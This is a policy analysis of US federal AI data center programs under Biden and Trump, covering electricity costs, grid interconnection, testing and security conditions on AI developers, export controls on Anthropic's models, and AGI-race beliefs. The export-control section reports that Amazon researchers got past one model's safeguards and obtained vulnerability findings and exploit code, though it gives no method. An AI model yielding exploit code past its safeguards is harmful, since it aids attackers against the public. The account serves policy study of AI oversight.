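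The pledge becomes enforceable when a company signs a contract with a utility or a state commission approves a special rate. At Paducah, for example, Kentucky's regulators can examine whether the power agreement protects other customers from added costs. Biden's cost term was part of a lease, so it would have been binding from the start, but only at a few federal sites. The pledge covers far more data centers, though it is much weaker for each one.

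### Household bills

*Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a blog post from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, reports that residential electricity rates rose sharply nationwide in the year before the pledge, for several reasons, and that experts doubt the pledge will work as intended.

The White House's evidence is mostly individual deals. The administration credits an agreement between Amazon and the utility Entergy with about $2 billion in benefits for customers in Mississippi, and says that data center deals in Wisconsin support a five-year rate freeze. In Louisiana, Meta is paying the full cost of connecting its data center, which is separate from the cost of the power plants that supply it. If the figures hold up, these deals do protect customers, but they don't show what the pledge achieved, because some signers had announced similar commitments before it.

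A data center can lower other people's bills. If a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility can supply them from spare capacity, that charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has no spare capacity, it has to build or buy more, and bills can rise.

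The pressure is greatest in the region run by PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. Power Magazine reports that the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day in the auction that ended on July 7, 2026. That comes to about $119 a year for each kilowatt, or $356 for a household that draws three kilowatts when demand peaks. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centers account for about 30 of those gigawatts.

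Data centers are therefore very likely raising bills across the PJM region, including in towns that have no data centers. A technology company can pay for every wire to its own site and still raise the auction price for everyone. Only the promise of new supply addresses this, and it will help only if the companies add enough power plants to end the shortage. The pledge is nine months old and power plants take years to build, so new supply from the pledge can't yet have had much effect on the auction price.

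### Connecting large loads to the grid

Biden's order included only modest plans for connecting large loads, the industry's term for customers of this size. It required the Energy Department to ask grid operators and developers about their procedures within 90 days, encourage improvements with advice and possibly money, and publish a report within a year. Trump revoked the order almost six months before the report was due.

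Energy Secretary Chris Wright took a more forceful approach. A 1977 law lets the Energy Secretary propose rules to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and set a deadline for it to act, though FERC makes the decision. Biden's Energy Secretary had the same power. On October 23, 2025, Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for loads above 20 megawatts. FERC then asked the public whether customers that agree to cut their use when power is short should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days. It also asked whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, which had been part of Biden's cost term.

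FERC also considered a narrower case about companies that want to put a data center beside a power plant and share its grid connection, an arrangement called co-location. In December 2025, it told PJM to create three new transmission services for such sites, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

FERC responded to Wright on June 18, 2026, by issuing "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees instead of adopting a national rule. The orders gave each operator 60 days to defend its rules for large loads or propose better ones, and 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. FERC named five areas for reform, including faster studies, protection against cost shifting, co-location, and new services for customers that can reduce their use. In its press release, FERC argued that the regions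 were too different for a single solution. Its order to PJM suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts (FERC (2026)), compared with Wright's 20, but FERC left operators room to set their own.

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that these orders changed no rules by themselves, so Wright got less than he had asked for. But analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) said the approach protected the commission, for now, from lawsuits over its authority. Because states have traditionally decided how retail customers connect, a national rule would have invited a challenge. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

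On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads because it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Under the plan, large loads without matching new generation could have lost power during shortages. The plan also included rules for customers that bring their own new capacity. It was probably the closest any grid operator had come to enforcing the pledge's promise of new supply. The decision made the limits of federal power clearer and left the matter largely to the states.

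PJM also planned to buy backup power supplies to cover its shortfall. FERC approved only part of the plan because it was concerned about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Trump, the technology companies and the regulators all agreed that households should not pay for data centers, but they had trouble writing a rule that assigned the cost to someone else.

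The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM now wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. A joint study makes sense because a data center and a new plant nearby may need fewer upgrades together than either would alone. The one-year review would still take about six times as long as the 60 days FERC had asked about for flexible customers.

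### Climate and reliability

A gas plant that opens in 2030 to supply a data center can run for 30 years or more, long after its first customer has replaced its chips several times. Supplying 10 gigawatts at Portsmouth year-round from gas alone, without carbon capture, would release about 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Biden's rule was meant to prevent this kind of growth in emissions, which the pledge does not address.

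The counterargument is that the grid needs plants that can run when demand is highest. FERC (2026) noted in a June order that PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement. The next auction was 6.8 gigawatts short. About 15 gigawatts of generation have retired in the region since 2022, according to Power Magazine. New solar panels without storage would not help fill such a gap after dark on a winter evening.

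The shortage is real and is a good reason to want dispatchable plants. It is a weaker reason to leave wind and solar off the list, because with batteries they can supply power in many of the hours when the grid has little to spare. It also doesn't justify dropping the carbon capture condition in principle, since a gas plant that captures its carbon can still run on demand. A stronger, practical objection to the condition is that developers have built very few power plants that capture 90 percent of their carbon, so it would have kept most new gas plants from supplying federal sites.

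The federal sites are still slow to build with gas power, and the full Paducah campus will miss Biden's 2027 target by years. Developers leasing sites under Biden's plan might well have been late too, but these delays weaken the claim that his clean power rule was the main obstacle to building quickly.

The size of the shortage is also uncertain. PJM first planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of backup supply, but Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) think it may need as little as 630 megawatts because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. If the data centers don't arrive, some of the gas plants meant for them will have no customer. Households could then have to pay for those plants unless their utility had put the companies' promise to pay regardless into a contract.

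## Safety and security conditions on AI developers

In his January 2025 order, Biden offered AI developers federal land partly in exchange for oversight of their models. Developers that leased the land would have had to protect their model weights, sign a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, disclose their investors and join regular national security assessments. Trump dropped these terms in July 2025. Less than a year later, his administration was controlling the release of leading models more tightly than the terms would have allowed, without tying that control to federal land.

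### The bargain

In the first of the order's five guiding principles, Biden called for better security at the laboratories that develop, store and use powerful AI, and for more work on the risks of future frontier models. The rules on weights and investors served the first aim, and the testing agreement and the assessments served the second.

The testing agreement was to cover any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored on the federal site, even if the company had trained it on private land. Biden also told AISI to evaluate publicly available models that it considered globally significant, wherever they were trained.

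Biden's terms required the data center's owner or operator, who may not develop the model, to sign the testing agreement. At Portsmouth, for example, SB Energy will own and operate the buildings where OpenAI plans to train models. Under those terms, SB Energy would have had to sign the agreement and then use its own lease to make OpenAI cooperate.

### Why Biden attached the terms to land

No federal statute required developers to let the government test their models. Just Security pointed out in its analysis of Trump's 2026 order that a president who wants a licensing system needs an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly block a system without plausible legal support. The same limit applied to Biden, whose 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report the results of their own tests but did not make them hand over their models.

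AISI therefore depended on voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. But they did not provide for publishing test results, and other frontier developers had not joined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

As a landlord, the government could make testing a term of the lease if federal leasing law allowed it. A company that refused would lose only the site. A signed lease would also have survived the revocation of Biden's order, though a later administration could have chosen not to enforce the testing term.

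It made sense to tie rules on protecting model weights to the use of federal land, because guards, staff checks and network controls are specific to a building. Tying testing requirements to land made less sense, because a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks is just as dangerous if its developer trained it on private land.

The main weakness of the conditions was their limited coverage. Biden asked for at least six federal sites, while developers were putting most of their data centers on private land, where none of the terms applied. The companies most opposed to testing would have been the least likely to bid. A company with data centers on both federal and private land could also have kept a sensitive model off the federal site.

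Biden's approach could still have applied to much of frontier AI development if federal sites had offered several gigawatts of power much sooner than private ones. Leading developers would then have found it hard to turn down a lease to avoid a testing agreement. But federal sites have so far been slow to open.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation, but he kept the center as the industry's main contact for testing and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Seven weeks later, Trump's advisers recommended in the AI action plan that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers.

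The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift under Trump from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The testing continued. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two governments' testers with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Anthropic had an interest in praising a voluntary arrangement, but it was also free to leave.

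The July 2025 order had little immediate effect on testing because no company had signed a lease under Biden's terms. But Trump gave up a way to make the testing binding on at least a few developers.

### Security terms in the solicitations

Agencies could still write security terms into their own leases. For Oak Ridge, the Energy Department included a prohibition on "entities of concern", a section on disclosing foreign connections and a security review of bidders. Sweetspot, a service that tracks government contracts, also lists restrictions on foreign ownership of tenants. These rules cover part of what Biden's investor term would have covered, but his term would also have applied to people who financed the models running on the site, as well as the builders and owners of the data center.

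None of the department's nine objectives for the Oak Ridge leases concerns testing models. One calls for "secure and scalable infrastructure", which is much vaguer than Biden's requirement to protect model weights under federal standards. The department reserved the right to add any requirements it needed to comply with the law or its own policies, so a final lease could still have included testing.

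Biden had wanted tenants to offer their models to the government for national security work. At Oak Ridge, the department was more interested in computing capacity and hoped the project could help meet the national laboratory's supercomputing and AI needs from as early as October 2028.

Perkins Coie reports that all four of the department's 2025 competitions focused on the same three types of project. The types differed in how they combined data centers with power plants, and none required a company to be training frontier models. The department does not appear to have announced a testing agreement for Portsmouth, Paducah or Savannah River, though a lease could contain an unpublicized one.

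Trump returned to data center security on June 5, 2026, in NSPM-11. He told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work on it with industry. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. It can cover data centers on private land, which Biden's lease terms could not, but Trump placed no duty on companies.

### The June 2026 order on early access

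In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. Trump's advisers responded with an executive order on advanced AI. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a more extensive draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

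Trump signed the reduced version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Every step is voluntary for developers, who can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

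The order applies wherever a company trains its models, so it avoids the main weakness of Biden's land bargain. But it covers fewer risks, because only cyber capabilities determine which models qualify, while Biden's testing agreement extended to "national-security or other significant risks". Trump also put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency in charge, and gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

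The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Biden's testing agreements with developers were also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service also found some of the tasks similar to those in Biden's 2023 order. It warned that the new system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks.

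### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted cyber defenders. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, Lutnick told Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

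The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had gotten around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

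Anthropic's technical argument is persuasive, even though the company had an obvious commercial reason to play down the problem. Withdrawing one model does little for security if attackers can get the same help from others. The government may have had other evidence, but the letter gave no details of its concern.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

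Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. CAISI had already tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's commitments were much like Biden's testing term, but Biden would have asked a company to accept testing before it received land, while Anthropic made its promises when its best models were under export controls.

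### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the use of these powers unprecedented. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, while Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from every country.

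Fable 5's users receive answers from the model but never see its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that it is a stretch to treat access as a transfer of the technology. The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. But under export rules, giving a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

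Trump's Commerce Department had made the June 2026 letter's controls harder to defend legally in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled technologies. A customer with employees in Canada sued within two weeks of the letter. A week later, Lutnick withdrew the controls, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide whether they were legal.

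The department also acted without the usual checks. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the department's undersecretary for export controls, said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), House members asked what the new use of these powers would mean for other AI companies.

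*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about the models themselves, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

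### A licensing system in practice

Adam Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that these steps amount to licensing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly only after the administration approved it in July, and Conner thinks the company had every reason to comply after seeing what happened to Anthropic. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials were also deciding which organizations got early access to new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

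Conner also sees the export controls as a stark contradiction of the June 2 order, in which Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The contradiction is less clear legally, since the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models and does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law. But Conner has a strong point in practice, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

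The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in early August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Biden's land terms would have been more transparent, because companies could have read them before bidding.

The secrecy matters because a government that can delay a release can use that power to demand other things from the developer. The James Madison Institute warned in May that such demands might begin with public safety and end with control over speech. The government could also make unreasonable demands as a landlord, but a developer that rejected Biden's lease terms could still have built and released its models elsewhere.

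Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the improvised approach on Trump officials' earlier dismissal of AI risks. He said in remarks carried by PYMNTS that they had not done the preparation or hired the experts they needed. His criticism is only partly fair, because CAISI already existed and had been working with developers. Keeping Biden's lease terms would not have helped with Fable 5, because none of the new data centers planned for federal sites was running in June 2026.

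The table compares the three ways in which the two administrations tried to oversee frontier models.

| | Biden's lease terms | June 2026 order | June 2026 export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those using federal sites | Those that volunteer | Anthropic |
| Source of authority | A lease | Voluntary agreement | Export law, with a disputed interpretation |
| Main risks | Theft of weights, foreign influence, national security and other serious risks | Cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities and foreign access |
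| Power to stop a release | None | None on paper | Yes, in effect |
| Result | No company signed a lease under them | Framework finished but unpublished by mid-October | Lifted after 18 days |

### Did the conditions matter?

One reading of this history is that views on AI risk changed the conditions on developers but did not affect data center construction. The events of June 2026 support this reading, because the administration had become more worried about what AI models could do but kept helping companies build data centers to train newer ones. On June 16, while Fable 5 was offline, the Permitting Council announced federal help with permits for SB Energy's campus in Ohio. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease most of that campus, less than two months after officials had asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

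The evidence from July 2025 is weaker because the White House gave no reason for dropping the testing term. Trump's officials took AI risk less seriously than Biden's did, which could explain the decision, but they may have dropped the term only because they were dropping the rest of the lease framework.

Alternatively, the conditions may always have been secondary. Biden's secretaries could have dropped any of them on national security or public interest grounds, and AISI could not have blocked a model that did badly in its tests.

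Biden made the security terms mandatory, while labor standards were only among the factors for comparing bids. This suggests he didn't want the security terms only for show. If a strong bidder had refused to sign the testing agreement, his officials' response would have shown how much they cared about it, but the departments never reached that stage.

The first reading explains the events of 2026 better, because officials tightened control of models when they saw a specific danger and left construction alone. The second is right that Biden prioritized building. He wanted tenants to accept testing, but neither he nor Trump made their leases or building permits depend on the results.

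## Belief in an AGI race as an explanation

If officials in both administrations believed in an AGI race, that would explain the continuity in infrastructure policy. An official who thinks AGI could arrive in 2028 and give its first owner a decisive advantage will want data centers built immediately, regardless of her views on wind farms or labor standards. She would keep Biden's offer of land and drop the requirements that slowed construction, which is roughly what Trump did.

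If belief in an AGI race explains the policy, the record should show that officials in both administrations expected very powerful AI within a few years. It should also show that they planned for data centers to open by then, because a data center that opens after the race has ended cannot help win it. And their policy should have changed when their expectations did.

Many quotations that seem to support this explanation support only a weaker belief, that AI matters in US competition with China. In that kind of competition, a country that falls behind loses sales, influence and some military edge, but it can still try to catch up. One way to tell the two beliefs apart is to check whether the speaker mentions a date, a threshold or a lead that rivals could never close. A statement without any of these could usually be made about batteries or shipbuilding too.

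In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, similarly separates the familiar contest with China for economic and military supremacy from the race toward AGI, and warns that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". But he describes the AGI race as one between humanity and its own creations, while the AGI-race belief is about which country reaches AGI first.

### What Biden's officials expected

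In 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, started a planning exercise on what the government should do if AGI arrived. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that officials met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves to see how a race might unfold. The Defense and Energy departments took part, at least two years before Biden ordered them in January 2025 to find sites for data centers.

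The results are classified, and people can take part in such an exercise without believing its premise. TIME also describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which former officials and researchers play out a race to AGI. The rules are based on its designers' view that extremely powerful AI is a few years away and probably dangerous, so the players face a race whether or not they expect a real one.

On the day Biden issued NSM-25, Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, described two camps of experts. One expected AI capabilities to build on themselves and grow exponentially, possibly within the decade. The other thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that putting existing systems to use would matter most. Sullivan didn't choose between them, and said he had to prepare the government for every scenario in that range.

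In the same speech, he said the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" in the next few years. He was treating data centers as a kind of insurance. Offering federal land for them would have cost the government little, because the tenants would have covered the costs. An official who saw only a one in ten chance of AGI by 2028 could have supported the policy, so the offer of land is weak evidence of how likely officials thought AGI was.

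Sullivan sounded more alarmed as he prepared to leave office. On January 13, 2025, the day before Biden signed his order, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He named the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later, he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The same article reports that Biden's senior officials said in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI, and that nothing else mattered.

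Those private remarks are blunter than what the officials said in public, but they concern China rather than AGI. They are also hard to reconcile with the January 2025 order, because Biden probably would not have included hourly matching in the lease terms if China had been his only concern.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, came closer to the belief in an AGI race. In March 2025, two months after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". In a passage quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said it would arrive under their successors, who would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy. Klein said conversations about AI policy tended to start from a forecast that AGI was two to three years away, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Biden's 2027 target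 fits that forecast well.

Buchanan was explaining his record after the fact, and in that passage he did not claim that the first country to succeed would gain an unbeatable lead. Sullivan did describe that possibility a year later in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), in a scenario where superintelligence is close, latecomers struggle to catch up and China is racing to build it. He presented it as one scenario among several, as he had in 2024. Biden's leading officials apparently thought an AGI race was likely enough to prepare for but weren't sure they were in one.

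### What Trump's officials said

Trump's officials often talked about a race with China. On inauguration day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best, and said it had cost far less to build. TIME reports that the release strengthened the White House's conviction that it had to let American companies move faster, though a cheap Chinese model could also have been used to argue that giant data centers were unnecessary.

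Vice President JD Vance brought this message to Paris three weeks later. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the AI future would "be won by building", from power plants to chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". This sums up Trump's infrastructure policy well. But the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reports that Vance also said in the speech that AI "will never replace human beings". Someone who expected AI to match people at most intellectual work would be unlikely to say this, except perhaps to reassure workers.

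Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department had the sites, sounded most like a believer. On February 28, 2025, the day Biden's first deadline for finding sites expired, Wright spoke at Oak Ridge with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman beside him. He said AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world "in the next several years" and called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. In WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, he says winning this race is as critical as winning the first one.

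Energy Secretary Chris Wright repeatedly compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. The comparison appears in the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), in a social media post covered in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*, and in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. The Manhattan Project's scientists were trying to build a specific weapon before Germany did, so the comparison suggests that the AI race also has a definite endpoint and a reward for reaching it first.

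But Wright may have meant less than that. The laboratories he was visiting grew out of the Manhattan Project, and the comparison was a natural compliment to the people who worked there. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025) records that he had called AI a "great power competition" earlier the same week, on a visit to the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia. That phrase expresses only the weaker belief. His program also had little in common with the Manhattan Project, which the government paid for and gave priority for scarce materials. Wright left the spending to private companies.

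In July 2025, Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". In his foreword, Trump wrote that AI and other new technologies could "reshape the global balance of power", and he wanted the country's technological dominance to be "unquestioned and unchallenged". This comes close to claiming that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the goal as supremacy in the race with China. At the launch, Trump said that America had started the AI race and would win it, according to CIO Dive.

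TIME points out that the plan does not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it as a White House adviser, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Belief in an AGI race usually depends on that feedback loop. Officials who reject the loop can still want to beat China, but they have much less reason to expect the contest to end suddenly with one winner.

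### The wording of the two orders

Neither infrastructure order, as published in the Federal Register, uses the term AGI or names China. Biden justified his order partly by pointing to competitors who were already "racing to take the lead". He also wanted to keep adversaries from using "powerful future systems" against the United States. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) defended the order in more ordinary terms, as a way to maintain the country's competitive advantage and protect its security. Trump's July 2025 order does not mention a race, but he wrote of moving "further into the lead" in critical manufacturing and technology.

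The absence of the term "AGI" from the executive orders is weak evidence against this explanation, because the lawyers who draft such orders need categories that agencies can apply, and AGI is too vague for that. Biden's phrase about powerful future systems suggests that he was thinking beyond the models of 2025. Trump's wording doesn't suggest this, but he could make the larger argument in his separate action plan.

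### What the completion dates can show

Both administrations set a 2027 target, which is better evidence of what officials believed than the expected completion dates of 2031 at Paducah and 2032 at Portsmouth. Those dates are much too late for a race that might end in 2027 or 2028, but officials may have wanted speed and failed to get it.

However, officials could have chosen the target date without believing in an AGI race. Given how long data centers take to build, an official who wanted some soon for jobs, for exports, or to please developers would have chosen much the same date.

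Late completion dates are also compatible with expecting AGI soon. TIME reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the first AGI during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but much of the capacity OpenAI has leased at Portsmouth would open after that. He may be hedging, or he may think that AGI will need enormous computing power once it exists, because every copy has to run on chips. Officials could have reasoned the same way, so the completion dates don't show whether they expected AGI soon.

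The Energy Department's response to the slipping target is more revealing. If its leaders had expected a decisive event around 2028, they should have cared most about how many megawatts each bidder could open by then, and they might have preferred a modest first phase in 2028 to a huge campus in 2031. Instead, the department gave no date for a first phase at Paducah, turned down the Oak Ridge proposals and announced no developer for Idaho. A staff shortage may explain some of this, but Wright would have had good reason to find more staff if he had thought the outcome of a new Manhattan Project depended on those sites.

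### Doubts about AGI in August 2025

On August 9, 2025, seventeen days after Trump signed the July 2025 order, his AI and crypto adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarized his main point: one model was unlikely to dominate all the others. In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks argued that a rapid takeoff toward AGI should have let the leading model improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores and the companies kept overtaking one another. He called AGI "overhyped" but allowed that the situation could change.

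Sacks had thus rejected the reasoning behind the AGI-race belief, but he still saw AI as a race. He wrote that vigorous competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race", and he considered the absence of a single dominant AGI good news.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, went further at about the same time, calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that OpenAI's new model GPT-5, which had disappointed many people, fit the existing trend and was weak evidence about the next several years. He thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable only if "imminent" meant within about a year. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos only eight months after GPT-5 came out supports Mowshowitz's view. But explaining the policy depends on what officials believed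 in 2025, even if they were wrong.

The remarks did not slow the federal program. Within three months of Sacks's post, the Energy Department had opened bidding for all four of its chosen sites and the Air Force had offered land on its bases. In January 2026, Sacks was still using the race to argue against caution. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports his warning that America could lose its lead because of pessimism.

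The AGI explanation is more plausible for the Energy Department than for the White House. Wright, not Sacks or Krishnan, controlled the sites, and he does not seem to have retracted his prediction about the next several years. But at the White House, Trump signed the July 2025 order and his advisers wrote the action plan. If Ball is right, most of his colleagues had doubted a sudden leap to superintelligence even before August, so the policy could not have depended on their believing in one.

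### Trump's changing remarks in the fall of 2026

Trump's own statements can also be compared over time. In mid-September 2026, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later, he created a task force on AI under his director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Even so, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that he opposed robust regulation, though he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

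Infrastructure policy did not change direction. The Energy Department was still promoting the Portsmouth campus in October, and the Army offered more land in November. No agency appears to have withdrawn land or added a safety condition to a lease because of the president's new tone.

A land program can't change much in a few weeks, and the Army had probably begun preparing its November offer well before Trump changed his tone. His remarks also concerned the danger of AI, not how soon AGI will arrive or who will build it first. A president who becomes more worried about AI might slow construction, or might speed it up if he thinks China will build the same systems anyway. Sullivan, for example, told TIME that the darker view of AI risk was "a distinct possibility", and saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win the race.

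The remarks do show which concern stayed constant. Even when Trump accepted guardrails, he made an exception for falling behind China.

### Selling chips to China

Restrictions on exporting advanced chips are a better measure of how strongly officials believe in a race than offers of land, because the restrictions reduce American companies' sales, while offering land costs the government little. Biden began restricting these exports in 2022 despite Nvidia's objections, and he was still adding controls in his final days in office.

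Trump later let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a 25 percent cut for the government, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Sullivan said China was constrained mainly by chips, rather than power, money or talent. In the United States, he thought the main problem was building enough power plants and transmission lines. He admitted that his planning exercise on an AI race had never considered that the United States might loosen its own controls.

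Anyone who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage would have a very strong reason not to sell their country's main rival the chips it most lacked. Sullivan, who was defending his own policy, describes the opposing view. He says Trump and Sacks want the world to run on American technology, and on that view a chip that Nvidia sells in China is a sale that a Chinese chipmaker loses. This strategy could make sense in a commercial contest lasting decades, but it is very hard to defend if the contest might end in 2028.

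The weaker belief fits Trump's record better, and Biden's officials held it too. It explains why neither president wanted the largest data centers to go abroad. But a president who only wanted to compete with China could have relied on tax breaks or faster permits for private land. Rivalry with China does not explain why both administrations turned to federal land, or why Wright's department adopted Biden's 2027 target without mentioning his order.

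## Institutional momentum as an explanation

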